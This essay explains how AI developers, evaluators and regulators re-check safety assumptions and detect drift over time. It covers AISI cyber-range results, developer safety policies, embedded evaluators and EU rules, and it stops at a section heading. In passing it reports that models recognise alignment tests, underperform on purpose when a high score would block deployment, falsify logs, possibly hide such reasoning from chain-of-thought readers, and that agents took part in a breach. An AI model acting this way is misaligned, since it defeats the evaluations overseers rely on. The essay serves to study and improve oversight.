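# Re-checking safety assumptions in AI development, and whether routine review catches drift

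## What is a safety assumption, and how does it become false?

A safety assumption is a statement people relied on when they judged an AI system safe enough to use. Re-checking it means finding out whether it is still true. AI developers test a new model before they release it, mostly to see whether it can do dangerous things and whether its safeguards stop people from making it do them. They use the results to decide whether to release it. That decision then stands for months, while the developer updates the model, customers find new uses for it and competitors release stronger models. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have dealt with the same problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

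A *safety assumption* is a statement that must be true for a safety judgement to hold, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If a company releases a chatbot because the chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making, the company is assuming, among other things, that the chatbot refuses in every language its customers speak. *Drift* is a gradual or unnoticed change that makes such a statement, once true or believed true, stop matching the facts. For example, a routine update might weaken the chatbot's refusals in Portuguese, and nobody re-runs the Portuguese tests.

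A *safety case* should state its assumptions in writing. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. For example, a developer might argue that the public can safely use a model because it could not help anyone build a biological weapon, and attach the test reports. The four parts of a safety case are the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which all this is valid. Assumptions belong to the scope. In the paper's example, they also limit how long the argument remains valid. The argument allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps), and for further training with up to 10% of the computing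 power used in pre-training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new safety case.

If Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are right in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, many AI safety cases contain less than that. They point out that engineers in older industries start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they scrap the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release and rely on the developer having found nothing wrong by then. When this goes badly, the result is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Researchers have since proposed safety cases that update themselves, but a buffer like the one above only helps with the changes its writer thought of.

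People re-check assumptions in several ways. A *scheduled review* happens on a set date, as when a team re-reads its safety case on the first Monday of every quarter. A *triggered review* follows an event such as a new model, a capability jump or an incident. For example, a developer might reopen its safety case the day after someone publishes a way around its safeguards. *Continuous monitoring* is automated checking that runs all the time and raises an alert when a measured condition fails, such as a program that counts refusals per hour and pages an engineer when the count halves. An *audit* is a review against stated criteria by people who did not do the work, whether inside or outside the organisation, as when a consultancy checks that a company ran every test its policy promised. These categories overlap, since a yearly outside inspection is both an audit and a scheduled review. Any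 of them can be measured by its *detection probability*, which is the chance that one review finds a fault that is present, and its *detection delay*, which is the time between an assumption becoming false and someone finding out.

### A model that failed a test

Suppose a developer tells a model to take over a simulated company network, and the model fails all ten times it tries. The developer concludes that the model cannot carry out a long network attack, and releases it. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, meaning the developer reasons that the system is safe enough because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

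Ten failures are weaker evidence than they seem, even if the set-up is sound. If the runs are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. That is 35% for *p* = 0.1 and still above 5% for *p* = 0.25. So the result is fairly consistent with a model that succeeds one time in ten, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt works.

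The conclusion also depends on at least five assumptions about the world. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, runs exercises much like this one, and its results give reasons to doubt most of these assumptions.

- **The testers drew out the model's full ability.** AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, concerns a model from the developer Anthropic. AISI allowed it 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt, and its performance was still rising at that limit. The model also failed a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so its failure was poor evidence about the industrial part.
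- **The model did not behave differently because it recognised a test.** A model that underperforms on purpose can leave much the same log of failures as one that lacks the skill.
- **Users have no better tools than the testers.** AISI expects that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on the results of its latest exercise, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.
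- **Safeguards stay switched on.** If some of the failures were really refusals, the result lasts only as long as the refusals do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, includes tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download. It occasionally refused a task. The testers asked again a few times and it complied.
- **Attackers have the resources assumed.** At list prices, AISI put a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model got less far, but a threat assessment that rules out amateurs on grounds of cost should probably not lean on that.

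Tests can also overstate what a model can do. AISI's early test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success there does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. In this respect, a developer who relies on a model's failure has slightly better evidence, because failing against an easy target is a stronger sign of inability than failing against a hard one.

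### The system, its use and the threat change

The test that comes closest to the example is a simulation that AISI calls The Last Ones. It takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Until April 2026 no model had finished it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier ones, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. AISI published further results in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

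| Model | AISI's report | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

The third row shows a problem for anyone designing a review, because the new checkpoint (a saved version of a model) had the same name as the model AISI had tested a month before. A company whose rule was "re-test when a new model comes out" would have had no reason to re-test it. The newer checkpoint's six successes against the older one's three could be luck, since two equally able models would produce a gap that large in that direction a little under one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also finished the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, so AISI seems right that it was stronger. An assumption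 fails most plainly when **the system changes**, through an update, a new tool or more training.

A model that learned from its users would change even if its developer never updated it. Today's developers mostly fix a model's weights (its internal parameters) before release, so that people use the same model that was tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that keeps learning after release. Users sometimes argue with its refusals, most of them for honest reasons. Because the assistant learns from what satisfies people, over thousands of conversations it learns to say yes when users argue. After six months, without anyone having attacked it, the assistant no longer behaves as it did in its original refusal tests. Constant testing would not be a simple fix, because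 the assistant would learn from the tests too. According to the essay, continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models and may be some way off, so this is a likely future source of drift.

**The way a model is used can change** even when the model doesn't. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of shorter cyber tasks, to keep results comparable over the years. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI adds that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits, which suggests that the gap between what models can do in tests and what they can do in use has been widening. This comparison comes from a laboratory and doesn't show what customers did, but the same change occurs when a developer tests a model on short conversations and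 customers later leave it working overnight.

A safety assumption can also become false because **the threat changes**, even if the model and its customers stay the same. A developer might reason that withholding a dangerous capability keeps it from attackers. How long that remains true depends on how far freely downloadable models lag behind. AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026.

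Forecasts of attackers' abilities become outdated in the same way. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. An analyst who allowed for a year of growth in November would have expected task length to increase by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. At the faster rate, attackers' models would reach that level in about seven months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were outliers or the start of a faster trend.

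AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but by December two had. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Even so, according to Help Net Security, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date, in effect asking them for a triggered review.

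### The measurement stops working

In the cases so far, the tests were roughly accurate, and the assumptions failed because circumstances changed. An assumption can also fail because **the measurement stops working**. One cause is evaluation awareness, where a model treats a situation as a test and acts accordingly.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, traces how this arose in the company's o3 model. The researchers read o3's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, over a stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that aimed only to make the model more capable. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended when it has an opening to misbehave. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably facing an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over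 that stage. None of the training tasks was an alignment test, so the habit seems to have been a by-product of the training. A test that gave accurate results early in training may therefore give misleading ones by the end, even if nobody has changed the test.

The evidence is mixed for the developer in the example, who was testing ability and not behaviour. On OpenAI's capability tests, the same kind of remark stayed at zero throughout, which is somewhat reassuring, but broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a set of questions and let it learn that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, while in a second version scoring below the threshold would block it. Signs of awareness grew over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly. In this test, which looks for deliberate underperformance,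 misaligned behaviour rose from 1.7% of samples at the end of that training stage to 10.8% in the released model. Real capability tests do not usually include a warning that a high score has a downside. A model that knows how developers' safety policies work might not need one, but the experiment does not test that.

Reading the chain of thought may not settle the matter for long either. In another test, where the model could falsify a log, reasoning of this kind fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between that training stage and release. Falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the later training worked or the model learned not to write such thoughts down.

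Tests also become less useful when models reach the top of the scale. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest short-suite tasks every time, even with the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can no longer calculate a task length. This problem is visible in the scores, whereas evaluation awareness can go unnoticed because the scores still look plausible.

### Practice departs from the written procedure

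The last of the five ways is that **working practice departs from the written procedure**, which can happen even when the model, its users and its attackers stay the same. AI developers have accidentally graded chains of thought during training when their own policies said not to, and have run tests on machines wrongly connected to the internet. In both cases, a safety argument that quoted the procedure would have misdescribed what the developers were doing. Three accounts from the study of accidents disagree about how organisations come to depart from their procedures.

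Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave the most general account of drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from the financial boundary, and workers push it away from the workload boundary by looking for easier ways to do the job. Together, these daily pressures move practice towards the accident boundary, which people often cannot see until they cross it. Backup protections make it harder to see, because breaching one layer usually has no immediate effect while the others hold. This drift can happen without anyone being careless. For example, a testing team with a release date might cut its test runs per model from ten to five, then reuse last month's results for a small update, with a sensible reason each time.

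In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 when engineers had known for years about damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The original design did not allow for such damage. When it first appeared, engineers analysed it, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next instance then looked normal by comparison. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her evidence showed that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, with formal reviews before every flight, but their shared idea of acceptable damage had shifted. This went against the popular story that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule.

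*Friendly Fire* (2000), by the army officer and organisational scholar Scott Snook, examines how two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Snook used the term "practical drift" for the way local practice slowly departs from written procedure as each unit adapts general rules to its own work. These adaptations do no harm, and often make the work go better, while the units have little to do with one another. They become dangerous when the units depend on each other closely and each acts as though the others still follow the written procedure. In Iraq, the helicopter crews and the fighter pilots had come to use different radio frequencies inside the same zone. In an AI company, the people who write a test might assume that the infrastructure team has isolated the machines, while the infrastructure team assumes that the test doesn't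 need isolation.

Rasmussen attributes drift to pressure from cost and effort, Vaughan to the way a group interprets warning signs, and Snook to sensible local adaptation among people who rarely meet. Comparing what people do with what the procedure prescribes should expose Snook's kind of drift. It could easily miss Vaughan's, because there the practice matches the paperwork and the standard itself has been loosened. A reviewer would have to go back to the original standard and ask what justified each relaxation. For Rasmussen's kind, the reviewer needs some independent estimate of how close the boundary is. Vaughan and Snook each worked backwards from a single disaster, so neither can say how many organisations drift in the same way and never have an accident.

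### Became false, or was never true

Some safety assumptions are false from the start, so "drift" does not describe them. In the Zero Energy simulation, AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network, but a misconfigured router let them fake connections from the inside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models had "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise." GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, but these consistent results could not by themselves have revealed that the starting point was wrong.

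Here the mistake made the test easier than AISI intended. A mistake can also make a test too hard. If a broken tool made the attack impossible, the developer in the worked example would see the attack fail ten times out of ten, and would see ten more failures each quarter the test was repeated. This is *false assurance*, confidence in safety produced by a check that could not have found the problem. Regular reviews that repeated the test would only increase it.

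To find an assumption that became false, a reviewer can rerun the old test, list what has changed in the model, its tools and its customers since the last approval, and see which assumptions those changes affect. If an assumption was false from the start, this comparison won't reveal a change, so the reviewer has to check the assumption directly. In the network example, that means inspecting the actual routes between machines instead of the diagram, or running a scripted attack that should succeed and seeing whether the test registers it.

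The two also differ in how many past decisions the developer has to revisit. If a safeguard stopped working in March, the developer has to revisit the decisions that relied on it since March. If it never worked, the detection delay runs from the first day of use, and the developer has to revisit every decision that relied on it.

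## How do AI developers organise the re-checking?

Anthropic does much of its public re-checking through Risk Reports, which are periodic accounts of how dangerous its models are, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets the rules for these reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

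### From draft to published report

Anthropic first picks a coverage date, at most 30 days before it publishes the report. The report must cover every model the public can use on that date. It must also cover any model that only Anthropic's staff use if the company decides it could pose much greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Internal models that do large-scale research without human direction must always be included.

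Anthropic's policy lists four dangers. A model might help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, or help a well-funded team to invent new ones. A misaligned model might sabotage important work, such as the training of its successor. Models might also automate research so thoroughly that AI progress speeds up dramatically. For each danger, Anthropic must present evidence of what its models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards in place and set out the remaining risk. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the total risk.

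The report must also describe noteworthy cases where Anthropic's safeguards changed or departed from the previous report's description, even temporarily. Anthropic must reassess whether the decisions it made between reports to use powerful models internally still look reasonable. This review of past conduct is the part of the report closest to a search for drift, because it compares what people did with what they had written down. However, Anthropic's own staff decide which departures are noteworthy.

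The second report, from August 2026, runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. It makes its argument in eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Under "Limitations", Anthropic lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A later reviewer can therefore check the assumptions one by one, which is harder when a company publishes only scores.

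Anthropic's own experts draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what should happen to the models. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

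The board and the Trust normally hear about a decision after the chief executive has made it. They have to approve the report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies already create.

### When outsiders must review it

The policy requires outside review of a report only when two conditions are both met. The report must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and its public version must leave out so much that a reasonable safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with it. The threshold is crossed only if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly connected to automation. Below that threshold, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report without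 having to show the full text to any outsider.

The Trust can close this gap by demanding an outside review of a whole report or of particular sections, a power it has had since April 2026, though Anthropic need not make the review public. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company. Reviewers receive a nearly complete text within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi noted that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report and thought it should do so next time.

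Anthropic has invited some reviews voluntarily. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined the chapter on automated research in both reports. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions about the February report and showed it a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. METR published the updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An outside review can therefore change a risk report even after the company has approved it.

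METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days after the August report's coverage date of 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

Employees can also expose problems. At least 200 of them see the unredacted report, and staff with ordinary clearance see a lightly redacted one. An employee who notices a departure from the policy can report it, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those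 it could not substantiate. If an investigation confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

### The interval and its history

Anthropic has to publish a risk report "every 3-6 months". In practice, only the six-month limit constrains it. The first report appeared in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, so the company used most or all of the six months allowed.

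The coverage date lengthens the possible delay. If a safeguard weakened on 16 July 2026, the day after the August report's coverage date, Anthropic could leave it out of that report and publish the next one as late as 14 February 2027, about seven months after the change. Its staff might find and fix the problem much sooner, but the timetable alone would not require Anthropic to tell the public before the February report.

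Anthropic must publish an analysis outside the normal cycle in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. These triggers depend on a model's ability, not its name, so an update like the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview could in principle require a new analysis.

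But someone at Anthropic has to judge that the difference is significant, and both triggers concern a more dangerous model. The policy does not require an off-cycle analysis when a safeguard stops working, customers start using an old model in a new way, or attackers find better tools. Anthropic generally describes changes to its safeguards in the next scheduled report.

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, evaluations were due every three months. Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024 and found four shortfalls, one of which was that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days had allowed more thorough efforts to draw out what a model can do. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

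Version 2 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods), or after six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. According to the policy's changelog, the earlier three-month rule had pushed teams to test often, at the expense of more comprehensive tests and better methods.

This reason is plausible because repeating a shallow test mostly adds false assurance. But Anthropic gave no figures for what its testers found or missed at either interval, and missing one deadline by three days is weak evidence that the deadline was unworkable. The company could also have kept a quick check every three months and added a thorough one every six.

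Since Version 3.0, in February 2026, the interval has set the deadline for a report on all the covered models together, while the company can test individual models at any time. So the six months of 2024 and the three to six months of 2026 apply to different things. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 for much the same reason it had given in 2024. It wanted reports to be thorough without its staff having to work in very recent changes at short notice.

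### What other developers promise

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also moved away from testing at numerical intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). In their 2025 versions, both companies relied mainly on events to trigger testing.

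The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must review each new frontier model. It must also review an existing model again if a significant change in how it offers the model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the earlier reports no longer apply. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines them and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

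These rules predate the breach of July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models set off an attack that compromised the AI company Hugging Face, and they may not reflect any rules OpenAI has adopted since. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. Developers would then have to state their assumptions before deciding on a release, which matters if a model can do damage during training or testing.

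The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies mainly on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For the levels that concern AI research, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the routine work behind these decisions. Google DeepMind runs automated tests and has specialists try to break the safeguards by hand, while OpenAI combines automated tests with deeper expert assessments.

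Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, sets the clearest consequences for models found to be risky. Meta promised not to release a model it judged "high" risk, and to stop developing one it judged "critical", until it had reduced the risk.

| Policy | Interval | Triggers | Reviewers | Published output | Consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | In-house experts, chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outsiders in some cases | Risk report; analyses of single models | Chief executive and officer decide; delay promised in certain competitive situations |
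| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed interval for testing | New frontier model; significant change in deployment | Safety Advisory Group, company leaders, board committee | Test results with major releases | Safeguards required before deployment, or already during development |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests, no fixed number of months | A model reaches a critical capability level | Internal governance bodies | Model documentation | Release waits until reviewers accept the safety case |
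| Meta, February 2025 | No fixed interval for testing | New frontier model that might enable a catastrophe | Senior decision-makers | Model cards and research papers | No release, or development stops |

Anthropic's policy has the clearest timetable of the four, but its commitment to pause is weaker than it used to be, a change that is contested. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it has not yet matched them. Otherwise it says only that it would strongly consider a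 pause.

### The model, the safeguards and the policy

Developers' policies often group three kinds of review under one heading. A review of **the model** covers what it can do and how it behaves. A review of **the safeguards** covers whether they still stop people, or the model itself, from causing harm. A review of **the policy** covers whether its thresholds and procedures still make sense and whether staff follow them. A good result in one review is little evidence about the others. For example, a company could test a new model carefully while failing to notice that a filter it installed a year earlier lets dangerous requests through.

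OpenAI's separate reports on capabilities and safeguards make this mistake somewhat harder. Anthropic has to cover both in each risk report. To test its safeguards between reports, it relies on monitoring of new threats, testers who attack the safeguards, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around them.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that would find such weaknesses at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It focused on the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September, and marked the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Such a system could test safeguards far more often than reports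 are published. However, Anthropic designed the comparison and graded the result itself.

Anthropic changes the policy more often than it publishes risk reports. After the February rewrite, it issued four new versions between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Two of them revised the definition of the threshold for automated research. In July, for example, Anthropic specified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It argued that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration. Because of these revisions, a finding in August that the threshold had not been crossed meant something slightly different from the same finding in February.

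The shuttle engineers in Vaughan's account also judged each flight against a standard that had changed. Anthropic at least records its changes in public, and the August report has a section on those made since February. Readers can compare the two reports by applying the old definition to the new evidence, though the redactions limit this.

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission outside reviewers to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from their review, so the reviewers could report that the company published a report late or failed to brief the Trust, but not that it reached the wrong conclusion while following the procedures.

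### Evaluators who stay in the building

Outside evaluators have mostly worked through visits or limited periods of access. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Assessing all four companies over the same month makes them easier to compare, but any changes made after the window closed would need another assessment.

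A short visit also makes evaluators depend on what the company gives them. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they needed six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

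In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to use *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company for an extended period with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September and wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation but did not explain how to conduct it.

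The companies then had to negotiate the details. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published because they feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to working with it.

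Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six people, with company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

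Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval, but receive less information. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier and was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

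OpenAI tried a more restricted arrangement before it made its promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study its system for monitoring AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions.

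Embedding reviewers with the teams they check could help them detect drift sooner. A visiting reviewer who reads the finished report would probably never know that a testing team had cut its runs, but a reviewer who works near the team might hear about it that week. Colleagues could also explain to the embedded reviewer how the work departs from the written procedure, which is the kind of drift Snook described.

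It is too early to know whether this works. METR's November review did not result from the September commitment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR's accompanying study of AI progress inside the company began well before that commitment and was separate from the embedded evaluators.

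Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, who need the companies' goodwill to be invited back. METR and Redwood acknowledged a version of this problem in their investigation of the breach. They said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

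### What the public cannot see

Most outsiders see only the policy and whatever the company publishes under it. They can check whether a risk report appeared within six months, but not whether the in-house critics had time to read the draft, whether the chief executive overruled them, or whether anyone compared a new internal model with the last one closely enough to notice that it was significantly more capable. Anthropic does not promise to publish the result of the yearly procedural check or the number of staff complaints.

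Redactions also make the conclusions harder for others to check. McCandlish accepted this about METR's November study, writing, "We redacted a lot." He argued that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's research would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word as well as Anthropic's.

METR's embedded staff can check some of this themselves, if they think to look. Everyone else usually has to rely on the company for evidence that a review did not follow the written procedure. For example, the public knows that Anthropic's evaluations finished three days late in 2024 because Anthropic disclosed it.

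## What do laws and standards require?

Some of the re-checking that AI developers used to do voluntarily is becoming a legal duty. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that require the largest developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they wrote. The rules mostly let each developer decide what to write, so what a company has to re-check depends heavily on what it promised.

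### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice from July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

Companies that sign the Code must maintain a framework describing how they assess and limit risk in general. After putting a model on the market, they must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it no longer works or that staff aren't following it. The reassessment must cover any departures from the framework since the previous reassessment and the reasons for them, which is a direct check for the kind of drift Snook described. Companies must send the framework and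 its updates to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, but the Code doesn't require them to send the list of departures automatically.

For each model, the company also writes a Model Report, which resembles a safety case. In it, the company must justify accepting the risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In effect, the company must record its main safety assumptions before release.

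The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples cover most of the ways an assumption can fail. They include further training, new tools, new uses and evidence that the original tests poorly predicted behaviour outside the laboratory. Serious incidents and near misses also count, even if they involved a similar model rather than the company's own. If the company deliberately makes a material change to a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This requirement would apply to a stronger checkpoint released under an old name.

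The Code also requires a company to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. This exception is weak when drift goes unnoticed, because a company may believe in good faith that nothing has changed and skip the review that would have shown otherwise. The Code does require monitoring after release and lighter tests along the way, which should catch some of these cases.

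The AI Office receives the reports almost entirely unredacted, and gets updates within five business days. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could start demanding information or ordering recalls on 2 August 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

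### Three American states

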